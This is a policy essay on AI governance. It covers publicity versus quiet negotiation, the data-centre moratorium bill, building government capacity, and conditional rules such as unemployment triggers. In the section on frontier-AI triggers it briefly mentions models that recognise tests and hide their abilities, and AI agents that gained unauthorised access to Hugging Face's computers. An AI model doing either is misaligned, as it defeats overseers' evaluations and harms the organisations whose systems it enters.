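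Leicht accepts that publicity is effective for stopping proposals. A coalition that ranged from Nashville artists to people worried about human extinction helped defeat attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. Its members had to agree only on what they opposed. Writing a law is harder, and he sees the same coalition dividing over what to ask for.

He supports this mostly with examples rather than data. Opposition to data centres fits his account, because it has grown with anxiety about electricity bills. The experiment on political narratives fits less well. Politicised messages lowered support for extreme petitions, which suggests talking about AI in political terms may divide people less than he fears.

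He also calls raising public attention to AI a gamble that makes both very good and very bad policies more likely. Someone who expects ordinary politics to handle AI tolerably well should avoid that gamble, but those who think the current path probably ends in catastrophe have less to lose, and Leicht acknowledges that they will accept unreliable progress. So two advocates could agree completely about how politics works and still disagree about publicity because one thinks AI is far more dangerous.

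### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal

Leicht's main example of what publicity produces is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Sanders introduced in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

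The Senate bill would indefinitely halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and expressly lifted the ban. Under those laws, federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and the government would need policies "to prevent job displacement". New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them. The bill would also ban exports of chips and other AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the export ban would cover almost everywhere at first.

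Leicht calls the bill "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea", and its text partly supports him. The safety condition applies to products before release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without approval. Existing data centres could keep running, so a developer close to automating its own research could continue with the computers it has. The condition on job displacement is so broad that officials could argue for years about whether a law had met it.

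Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, adds that the bill would catch many facilities that have little to do with AI. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to one rack of servers. Ordinary cloud-computing centres can meet the second description. Purser expects construction to move abroad, as it did when Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 and technology companies committed billions to neighbouring countries. The export ban is meant to prevent this, but she objects to using American influence over chip supplies for domestic labour and environmental goals.

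Leicht also claims that even the bill's would-be supporters now defend it only as a way to "send a message", and some of them do. In the comments on Purser's essay in Asterisk, one reader argued that the bill could introduce people worried about jobs or the environment to larger dangers from AI while taking their own concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the campaign for more housing, which unites property developers, free-market enthusiasts and socialists who otherwise dislike each other.

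But others defend what the bill would do. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presents it as a way to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up". Another reader of Purser's essay called the bill, with its export ban, the "closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed that it would slow AI at least slightly if it could pass.

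Leicht rated the data centre moratorium bill's chances as close to zero. When Sanders introduced it, most lawmakers in both parties rejected it, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman said it would hand China the lead in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Its prospects have since improved. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Two weeks later Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House committee that controls which bills reach the floor, joined other members in demanding that Congress pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). President Trump wants more data centres and could veto the bill, so it remains unlikely to become law while he is in office.

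The bill is weaker evidence against publicity than Leicht suggests, because he also thinks Sanders's wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway. If so, silence from AI safety advocates would not have prevented the bill. But the advocates might have changed its contents, and Leicht says they should have offered Sanders tested ideas on workers and redistribution before he chose his own. That is an argument for working with populists earlier and more closely.

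### Whether quiet settlement is democratic

Besides private meetings, Leicht suggests that AI companies and supporters of regulation use their political spending to persuade candidates to talk about other subjects. Voters could reasonably object to wealthy groups deciding whether elections address a technology that might change everyone's life.

Leicht says this objection troubles him too. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, after which the public can judge their record. He wants to give them until at least the next presidential election, in 2028, and describes this as delaying public involvement rather than preventing it.

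Leicht's answer works only if voters can later see what politicians did and can still change it. Neither is certain, because voters will struggle to judge a compromise if both sides have paid to keep it out of campaigns, and some forecasters expect AI companies to automate their own research during 2027, in which case the election could come after the most important decisions. The answer is more convincing for someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s, but that person also has more time to persuade the public and less need to settle things quietly.

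Quiet bargaining also favours whoever is already powerful. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public isn't paying attention, officials and organised interests determine policy, and that under the Trump administration this would mean faster AI development with few safeguards. Leicht replies that supporters of AI regulation are no longer "scrappy NGOs", because they have money, good ideas and connections in Washington. Those advantages get officials to listen to them, but not necessarily to agree.

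A legislature can reduce the democratic problem by working out the details quietly and then publishing the text, holding hearings and setting a date to review the law. Voters would have a specific text to judge, even if few of them followed the drafting. This would give up some of the secrecy Leicht wants but keep much of the room for compromise.

### Whether companies would compromise without pressure

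Many supporters of regulation doubt that AI companies would agree to meaningful rules in private. Leicht calls this worry rational but argues that companies should compromise out of self-interest, because refusing pushes moderate advocates towards populists who would accept much more damage to the industry. The prospect of a public backlash would then force a deal before the backlash arrives.

The incentive can be written as an inequality. Let *K* be the cost of a compromise to a company, and *H* the cost of a harsh law. Let *p*₀ be the chance of the harsh law if the company refuses to compromise, and *p*₁ the chance if it agrees. Ignoring other benefits, compromise pays when:

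*K* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*

Suppose, for illustration, that the harsh law would cost the company $100 billion and that compromising would cut the chance of it passing from 30% to 20%. The company should then accept a compromise costing up to $10 billion. If populists would campaign just as hard after the deal, compromising wouldn't reduce the chance of the harsh law, so the company would gain nothing by agreeing.

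Leicht's plan therefore needs the public to be angry enough to frighten companies, and a deal that calms that anger. Quiet advocates can't supply the anger, so they depend on the louder campaigners whom Leicht criticises. They also can't control whether the deal calms the public, because politicians like Sanders would not be parties to it.

Public pressure produced concessions in 2026, though mostly about electricity. In March, after complaints about rising bills, Trump invited large technology companies to the White House to commit to generating their own power. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois reversed his earlier position and withdrew tax breaks for data centres. These concessions addressed what voters were angry about but did nothing about dangerous AI models, which supports Leicht's claim that public attention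 is a poor tool for frontier safety.

Pressure can also make companies fight harder. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns for the moratorium, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the industry's heavy election spending was among the best evidence of his campaign's momentum. He may be right, but the spending also helps elect candidates who oppose regulation.

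### Whether extreme demands discredit moderate ones

People who favour bold demands often say such demands move the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians treat as respectable. For example, a proposal to stop building data centres might make an audit requirement look modest. Sceptics reply that congressional staff have little time and judge unfamiliar proposals partly by who supports them, so an extreme demand can make moderate allies look unreasonable too. Research on social movements offers some evidence that radicals increase support for moderates and some that they reduce it.

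Recent campaigns for data-centre moratoria favour raising public attention. When Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, it found that most people dismissed the idea. Sanders became the first member of Congress to back one late that year, and most Democrats who were asked about it disagreed. By August 2026, Axios found candidates from both parties supporting pauses in their own states, including Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, who wanted a one-year moratorium. New York had by then passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres.

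Sanders deserves only part of the credit. Local opposition was also growing for other reasons, and he may have joined a popular movement as much as he led it. Power prices had already helped Democrats win elections in three states in 2025. Purser notes that Denver's moratorium, which Sanders cited as vindication, came from concerns about land and electricity.

A more extreme demand has spread much less. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that people cannot control. None endorsed it, and almost none criticised it. About half didn't reply, so the lack of criticism may reflect caution more than sympathy. Still, it suggests that the demand had not yet embarrassed the party enough for its leaders to disown it.

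Partisanship may be a greater danger than extremism. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* argues that local campaigns succeed because they belong to neither party, and that progressives could waste this advantage by labeling the campaigns as their own. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, is more hopeful that the issue can unite rural and urban voters, though she sees this as a way to enlarge the Democratic coalition. All nine House cosponsors of the moratorium are Democrats, while the state-level pauses have prominent Republican supporters. Purser thinks the federal bill could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause but could also prompt Republicans to develop their own proposals.

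Keeping attention low may no longer be possible. Introducing a later interview with Leicht, ChinaTalk said that attention to AI felt very different from six months earlier, with data-centre protests spreading across the country. Advocates can still influence what politicians do with that attention. Rahm Emanuel was the only potential presidential candidate to criticise Sanders's proposal to Axios. He said that a pause was fine but asked, "then what?"

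## Building government capacity and rules that switch on later

A government can have strong public support for regulating AI and still lack the staff, information and legal powers to do it well. Some researchers therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules now but build the ability to impose them later. Others propose conditional rules, which a legislature passes now but take effect only if a measurement crosses a set threshold. Both ideas appeal to people who think transformative AI could arrive soon but aren't sure, because neither costs the economy much if it is decades away.

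### The case for "radical optionality"

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, argue in their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality* that governments should start building the institutions to oversee AI before they know which rules they will need. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, and that nobody yet knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build.

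In a shorter statement of the strategy, Bullock (2026) contrasts it with two alternatives. Libertarian writers favour the first, "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and otherwise leave AI companies alone. Winter and Bullock reply that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, so a technology of similar military importance will need some rules. The second is to restrict frontier models until developers prove them safe. Winter and Bullock object that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers made obsolete almost immediately.

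The strategy is "radical" because it would have governments devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparation. The argument is that even a 5% chance of helping is enough to justify a measure. This is more convincing for money than for political capital or staff. A government can borrow more money, but a legislature that spends months on one AI bill has less time for others, and only so many engineers will leave an AI company for a government salary.

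Winter and Bullock's first priority is for the government to collect information from AI companies. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring the companies that build the most advanced systems to tell the Commerce Department the results of their safety tests and how they protect their model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but accepted the principle. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, a law meant for mobilising industry in national emergencies. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

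Employees could supply some of the same information. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing catastrophic risks. A bipartisan bill from Republican senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Winter and Bullock think this matters because releasing a very dangerous model may be legal. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Publishing a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law.

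They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, but cost thresholds evidently become outdated, just as compute thresholds do.

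Finally, Winter and Bullock want Congress to leave state AI laws in place until it has something to replace them with. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so the ban would probably have stayed in force for years without a federal law to replace the state ones.

### Who in government understands AI

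Winter and Bullock think recruitment matters more than any of these powers. AI companies can pay many times a government salary, and American agencies hire slowly. In the European Union, political pressure to balance the nationalities of staff makes hiring even harder.

Britain has done the most to build government expertise in AI. Its government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in mid-2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Successive Conservative and Labour governments made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of the institute's performance targets. The institute published its first test results on leading models in May 2024, so a government that is willing to pay can build useful expertise in about a year.

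AISI receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Winter and Bullock. The two have jointly tested models before release. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, a wider role and more money. OpenAI and Anthropic have also supported a larger role for CAISI. But when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI, people in Washington treated their bill as a political statement. A cheaper proposal is a "reserve corps" of experts who would keep their private jobs and advise the government in an emergency.

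The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, comes to similar conclusions in *The closing window for AI governance*. It wants technical experts throughout government, procedures that let officials revise policy quickly, and better foresight that combines scenario exercises with specific numerical forecasts. The EU's AI Act shows why procedure matters, since it took more than three years to pass, will be hard to amend, and leaves out defence and labour-market disruption. The Centre also claims that rapid change is coming however capable AI turns out to be, but this has less support because it is based on ten scenarios that the Centre wrote itself.

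Neither work estimates how long each measure would take. The rough estimates below, counted from the day a law passes, are based on how long similar measures have taken and how much each would have to change.

| Measure | Time needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports from frontier developers | Under two years | Few companies, and officials already have a draft rule |
| Whistleblower protection | Under two years | Needs no new agency |
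| A larger, permanent CAISI | Under two years | The agency exists and can copy AISI |
| Reserve corps of experts | Under two years | Members stay in their current jobs |
| Technical experts throughout government | Five years or more | Many agencies need new pay and hiring rules |
| Protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services | Five years or more | Companies may have to rebuild facilities and change suppliers |
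| Faster procedures for revising law | Five years or more | Legislatures and courts must accept changes to their own powers |

The first estimate could easily be too optimistic. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, still had no final rule more than four years after it passed, although it covers far more companies than a rule for frontier developers would. If AI companies automate their own research during 2027, even the quickest measures would only just be starting to work.

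Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may eventually stop being enough. They don't say what evidence would show that this had happened, so officials would have to decide while companies and forecasters were still arguing about it. A conditional rule specifies that evidence in advance.

### Measuring displacement and making commitments early

Hall thinks it is too early to design a new economic settlement, but he wants governments and AI companies to prepare for any backlash before it starts by building what he calls "scaffolding" for a later response. He borrows the idea from the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who studied how institutions built in calm times can bind governments in turbulent ones.

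The first part of Hall's scaffolding is measurement. Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on how people use their models, but Hall doubts that such data can reveal enough about job losses. He wants the government to get better at counting job losses and determining whether AI caused them. Members of both parties support bills to do this, though the bills would produce very different data.

- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, is the strictest, because its compulsory reports on layoffs would be due every quarter, as Maruccia explains in *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is impacting jobs*.
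- The Workforce Transparency Act, from Warner and the Republican Ted Budd, would create a public database within a system that agencies must set up in 180 days. Companies could choose whether to contribute, and agencies could not hold a refusal against them, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it.
- A bill from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat John Hickenlooper would add questions about AI to federal surveys, as reported in CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

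Voluntary data may help researchers, but would be a poor basis for a rule that costs companies money, because the companies with the worst figures could stop contributing. Compulsory reports are harder to avoid, although an employer still decides which layoffs to attribute to AI. Survey questions are probably the best way to detect changes that involve no layoffs. Experts told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that AI's biggest effect may be to change what people do at work, according to CQ Roll Call.

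A plan by Gene Sperling and Jacob Leibenluft, who both worked in the Obama and Biden administrations, would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics an extra $1 billion over five years to track changes in the labour market as they happen. The $1 billion figure comes from a hostile summary of the plan, the Free Beacon's *Democrats Eye $46 Billion Welfare Spending Blowout to Combat AI ‘Dislocation’*.

Hall's second proposal is a set of commitments that take effect automatically if a specified condition is met. AI companies might promise to share profits and compensate displaced workers if measured unemployment reached a certain level. Someone who expects mass unemployment would value this promise highly, while a company that doubts it will happen could accept the promise at a low expected cost. For instance, if a company thinks there is a 5% chance of having to pay $20 billion, the expected cost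 is about $1 billion. The commitment would need to be a law or a binding contract, because by the time payment fell due, the company might have new owners or enough political influence to escape it.

Third, Hall wants economists and political scientists to study policies such as profit-sharing that depends on automation, and taxes on monopoly profits that don't discourage productive investment. He thinks they may have only a couple of years to do this, or less if AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

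### How to build a conditional rule

A conditional rule needs an indicator, a threshold, a consequence and a way to end. It may also require proof that AI caused the change. In general form:

If indicator *X* stays at or above threshold *T* for *k* months, consequence *C* applies until *X* falls below a second threshold *S* or a fixed date passes.

Setting *S* a little below *T* stops the rule from switching on and off whenever the indicator moves slightly. A larger *k* prevents false alarms caused by one unusual month, but it also delays the response.

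American unemployment insurance has contained a rule of this kind since 1970, when Congress created "extended benefits", extra weeks of payment that become available when unemployment is high. In 2025, Senator Michael Bennet and colleagues proposed new triggers for them in the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*. Under that bill, 13 extra weeks would become available if any one of three conditions held, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025):

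- The state or national unemployment rate averaged at least 5.5% over three months.
- The national three-month average rose at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the previous 12 months.
- The insured unemployment rate, which counts people claiming benefits, reached 5%.

The second condition responds quickly, but its comparison period moves forward each month. If AI pushed unemployment up to 9% and it stayed there, the second condition would stop holding after about a year, because 9% would have become the new low, while the first would continue to hold. The third depends on people claiming benefits, and many unemployed people don't. In 2026, claims did not rise along with unemployment, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Graduates who can't find a first job usually lack the earnings history needed to claim, so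 the third condition would be especially bad at detecting a fall in hiring.

The hardest design problem is attributing job losses to AI. If workers must prove that AI cost them their jobs, few or none may qualify, as happened at first with Trade Adjustment Assistance. A rule that pays everyone when unemployment is high avoids that problem, but it will also pay people who lost their jobs in an ordinary recession. That is acceptable for unemployment benefits, since those people need money too. A tax on AI companies triggered the same way would be harder to justify, because the companies could reasonably object to paying for a recession caused by high interest rates.

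The consequence must also be ready to take effect without another vote, which requires funding it in advance and making sure an agency can deliver it.

### Senator Wyden's bill

On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced a bill that would extend unemployment benefits when unemployment is high (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). CBS News reports that benefits would last 52 weeks if the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with a current standard of up to 26. Wyden said that Congress should repair unemployment insurance "before the next economic crisis" (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026).

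The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would also make permanent changes. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of ordinary unemployment benefits by January 2028; some now offer as few as 12. The federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits, which states now share and can least afford in a recession. The bill would also exempt extended benefits from automatic budget cuts and set rules for any benefits a worker has left when a state's period of high unemployment ends.

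World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, a Chinese-language summary of New York Times reporting, describes the additional 26 weeks as time for workers to learn new skills. A separate part of the bill covers "transition wages" for retraining, so some of the extra support may not depend on the unemployment rate.

A threshold of 8.5% is high. Since the 1960s, the national rate has reached it only in 1975, in the early 1980s, after the 2008 financial crisis and in 2020. Suppose unemployment starts at 4.2% and then rises by 0.3 points a month, an assumption chosen for illustration. The time until it reaches the threshold is:

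*t* = (8.5 − 4.2) / 0.3 ≈ 14.3 months

Suppose also that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. Over the same period it grows by a factor of:

2^(14.3/4) ≈ 12

If AI systems could do three-hour tasks when unemployment began to rise, they could do 36-hour tasks, almost a full working week, by the time the extra benefits started. If unemployment rose half as fast, the trigger would take almost 29 months to activate, and task length would grow about 140-fold in that time. Slower job losses would therefore give AI more time to advance before the benefits started. The trigger might never activate, because the economists Hall cites expected unemployment of only 6% even if AI progressed rapidly.

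The delay would also leave some workers without benefits. Someone who lost their job at the start would use up 26 weeks of ordinary benefits about eight months before unemployment reached 8.5%. Under Bennet's 2025 bill, the same rise in unemployment would meet the 0.5-point condition in the third month and the 5.5% condition in the sixth, in time to prevent that gap. Wyden's bill may have triggers other than the 8.5% figure, since it also has a section on improving the triggers for extended benefits. If these include similarly low thresholds, the bill would help displaced workers much sooner.

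Even a late trigger is better than improvising. In 2020 weekly unemployment claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million, and by then it was too late for the broad reforms earlier commissions had recommended, according to NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). Congress had to add three temporary programmes instead, including Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered people the ordinary system excluded. In *Dem policymakers plan to exploit AI job fears*, the conservative think tank AEI says 36% of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance payments were improper and accuses Wyden of wanting to repeat the programme.

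AEI wrote before the October bill, but its warning about fraud applies to any plan that covers many new people. The risk of fraud is also a reason to build the system early. States created the pandemic programme in weeks, with outdated computers and few ways to check who was applying. A conditional rule gives them time to test how they check applicants. The Free Beacon adds the standard economic objection that longer benefits reduce the incentive to look for work. That effect is smaller when there are few vacancies, which is a good reason to tie extra weeks of benefits to high unemployment.

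Longer unemployment benefits still suit a temporary fall in employment better than a permanent one, because extending them from 26 weeks to 52 won't bring back an occupation that has disappeared.

### Triggers for frontier AI

A lagging trigger such as unemployment can work for income support because money still helps people after they have lost their jobs. It would be a very poor trigger for rules on dangerous AI models. An AI company might automate its own research more than a year before unemployment reached 8.5%, or criminals might use a model to build a weapon before then. Unemployment could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

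A rule for frontier AI that switches on later needs an indicator that changes before the harm happens. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then commitments", and a legislature could make one depend on what models can do. For example, if an independent test showed that a model could break into well-defended computer networks without human help, the developer might have to strengthen its security before using that model further, even internally. Another indicator could be how much AI has accelerated AI research.

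A law that took effect once AI was improving at twice its earlier rate would be hard to apply to METR's assessment of Anthropic. The best estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, just below the threshold, but much of the confidence interval was above it. The law would have to specify how certain the evidence must be and whether the developer or the regulator bears the burden of proof. The assessment also took 11 weeks. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about half in that time.

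Developers may also avoid the trigger by not testing. A legislature could prevent this by applying the rule automatically to any frontier model that has not passed an approved test by a set date. Models that recognise tests and hide their abilities are a harder problem, because their passing a test would prove little.

Incidents can also trigger rules, and they can reveal what tests miss. A rule could take effect whenever a developer's AI agents gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Investigators would get immediate access to the developer's records, and the developer would have to stop using the system involved until the investigation ended. A badly set threshold can miss serious incidents. California's reporting law, for example, did not cover that attack. An incident trigger also can't prevent the first incident, so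 it works only if smaller failures come before a catastrophe, and Leicht doubts they will. Capability triggers don't depend on that assumption. A government would do better to use both, and to attach modest consequences, such as an inspection, to the triggers most likely to give false alarms.

### Whether the capacity would last and be used

All these rules depend on institutions that a new administration can weaken. Biden's reporting rule disappeared within months of his leaving office. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, as CAISI and shifted its mission toward national security and American competitiveness. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated major hacks, no longer exists. Official statistics are vulnerable too. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report,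 and a president who wanted to avoid triggering a costly rule would have a similar motive to dismiss officials.

Writing an agency or a trigger into law protects it better, since Congress is slow to repeal laws, but Congress is just as slow to pass them. World Journal reports that bills like Wyden's have stalled and that Republicans have mostly followed Trump's hands-off approach to AI. All three cosponsors of Wyden's bill are Democrats, and even if Congress passed it, Trump could veto it.

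Governments could also abuse greater capacity. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their plan and concentrate on information and expertise, which are harder to abuse. This is sensible if there are ten years to prepare, but if a dangerous system appears next year, officials might understand the problem well and have no legal way to stop the system. Narrow conditional rules could partly address this, because Congress would define in advance both the power and the circumstances in which officials could use it.

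Officials may also be reluctant to use the powers they have. In 2016 the Federal Reserve adopted a framework for making large banks hold extra capital when financial risks build up, but it kept the requirement at zero for at least the next nine years. The Bank of England has a similar power and has used it repeatedly. An automatic trigger removes the regulator's discretion, but legislators can still intervene. In 1997 Congress enacted a formula to cut Medicare's payments to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. It repeatedly postponed the cuts from 2003 and abolished the formula in 2015. AI companies would lobby hardest for a similar reprieve when a trigger was about to take effect.

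## What has moved governments to act on AI so far

By December 2026, China, the European Union and three American states had enacted binding rules for AI developers, and even the US Congress had passed a narrow law covering AI-generated images. No government was dealing with mass job losses from AI by then, so governments can act on AI before such losses occur.

News reports often describe attention, voluntary agreements and binding laws as "action" on AI. Attention means hearings, speeches and poll results, which oblige nobody to do anything. In a voluntary agreement, companies make promises they can abandon without legal penalty. A binding law creates duties that a court or agency can enforce, though often only years after it passes. The last column of the table shows the time from the first published proposal to the date the duties apply.

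| Action | What prompted it | What government did | Binding? | From proposal to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, October 2022 | Rivalry with China | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China | Yes | Two weeks or less |
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | ChatGPT and worry about political content | Required security reviews and content controls for public chatbots | Yes | 4 months |
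| White House commitments, July 2023 | Attention after ChatGPT | Obtained safety promises from seven companies | No | None |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Attention after ChatGPT | Required reports on the largest training runs | Yes, until January 2025 | 3 months |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Product safety and fundamental rights, later ChatGPT | Banned some uses and regulated others | Yes | 3 years 9 months for the bans, 6 years 7 months for most high-risk uses |
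| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Warnings of catastrophe | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it | No | Never |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Sexual deepfakes | Made publishing them a crime and required websites to remove them | Yes | 23 months |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | The SB 1047 veto and the expert report that followed | Required safety plans and incident reports | Yes | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Warnings of catastrophe and California's example | Required safety plans and incident reports | Yes | 22 months |
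| Trump's order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Industry complaints about differing state laws | Told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court | Only on federal agencies | Immediate |
| Illinois' SB 315 | California's example | Required incident reports | Yes | Under 2 years to enactment |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and executives' warnings | Obtained safety promises from six companies | No | None |
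| Local data-centre votes, November 2026 | Water, noise and electricity bills | Banned or restricted construction | Yes, locally | Varies by place |

Job losses prompted none of these actions. Officials acted fastest when they used powers they already had. The Commerce Department, for example, restricted chip exports under existing law without first publishing a proposal.

The Take It Down Act shows that Congress can act on AI even when there is no mass unemployment to prompt it. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, after teenage boys had used AI to make nude images of girls at their schools. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The bill addressed a harm with identifiable victims and had the support of large technology companies, neither of which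 is true of most proposals for regulating frontier AI.

### The policy window after ChatGPT

ChatGPT made AI a political subject within months of its release. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk at a summit in Britain.

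Voters already favoured caution. In a July 2023 survey of 1,001 people, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. A new think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI commissioned the survey, which is some reason to doubt the exact figures, but the gap is too large for question wording to explain all of it.

The political results were much smaller than this support suggests. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) concludes that advocates attempted more than the policy window allowed. By then Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Biden's order was at risk. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

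Leicht partly blames the timing. Advocates were asking for rules on systems that did not yet exist, so the rules would immediately bring paperwork and new reporting duties without visibly improving anyone's life. Advocates also needed vivid examples, and some officials came away from meetings about AI-designed pathogens believing the danger was closer than it was. When later evidence suggested that current models added little risk, the people who had warned them lost credibility.

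He thinks advocates should have concentrated on institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which built expertise and provoked little opposition. Britain's institute survived a change of government, which supports his view, but the American one did not keep its original mission.

Leicht also predicted that opponents of SB 1047 would regroup quickly, and more effectively, when California next tried to regulate frontier AI. California passed SB 53 ten months after he wrote, but it was a more modest bill, so he was right that SB 1047's defeat had reduced what advocates could get.

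His overall verdict depends on whether the period after ChatGPT was the only window. If it was, he says, advocates should have pushed even harder for binding rules. If more were coming, they used up goodwill too early. Another window did open in July 2026, which favours his second reading.

### State laws and the attempts to block them

The SB 1047 veto eventually led to three state laws. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. He added its main duties for frontier developers only in July, after the expert report that Newsom had requested. The law took effect in January 2026, about six months after he added those duties.

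New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 then adopted California's definition of a reportable incident.

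These laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and none requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Legislators in all three states acted on warnings of future harm, but they passed far weaker measures than people expect after a disaster.

The state laws then prompted federal politicians to act against regulation. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and failed. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws it considered unlawful, and told agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal money from those states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides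 them.

In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to legislate on children's safety, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and AI education. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills over two sessions, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

### The European Union, China and Britain

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Its officials were extending the EU's existing approach to product safety and were also worried about discrimination and surveillance. No European government was facing job losses or mass protest over AI at the time. Europe is therefore the clearest counterexample to the claim that governments wait for job losses before they act on AI.

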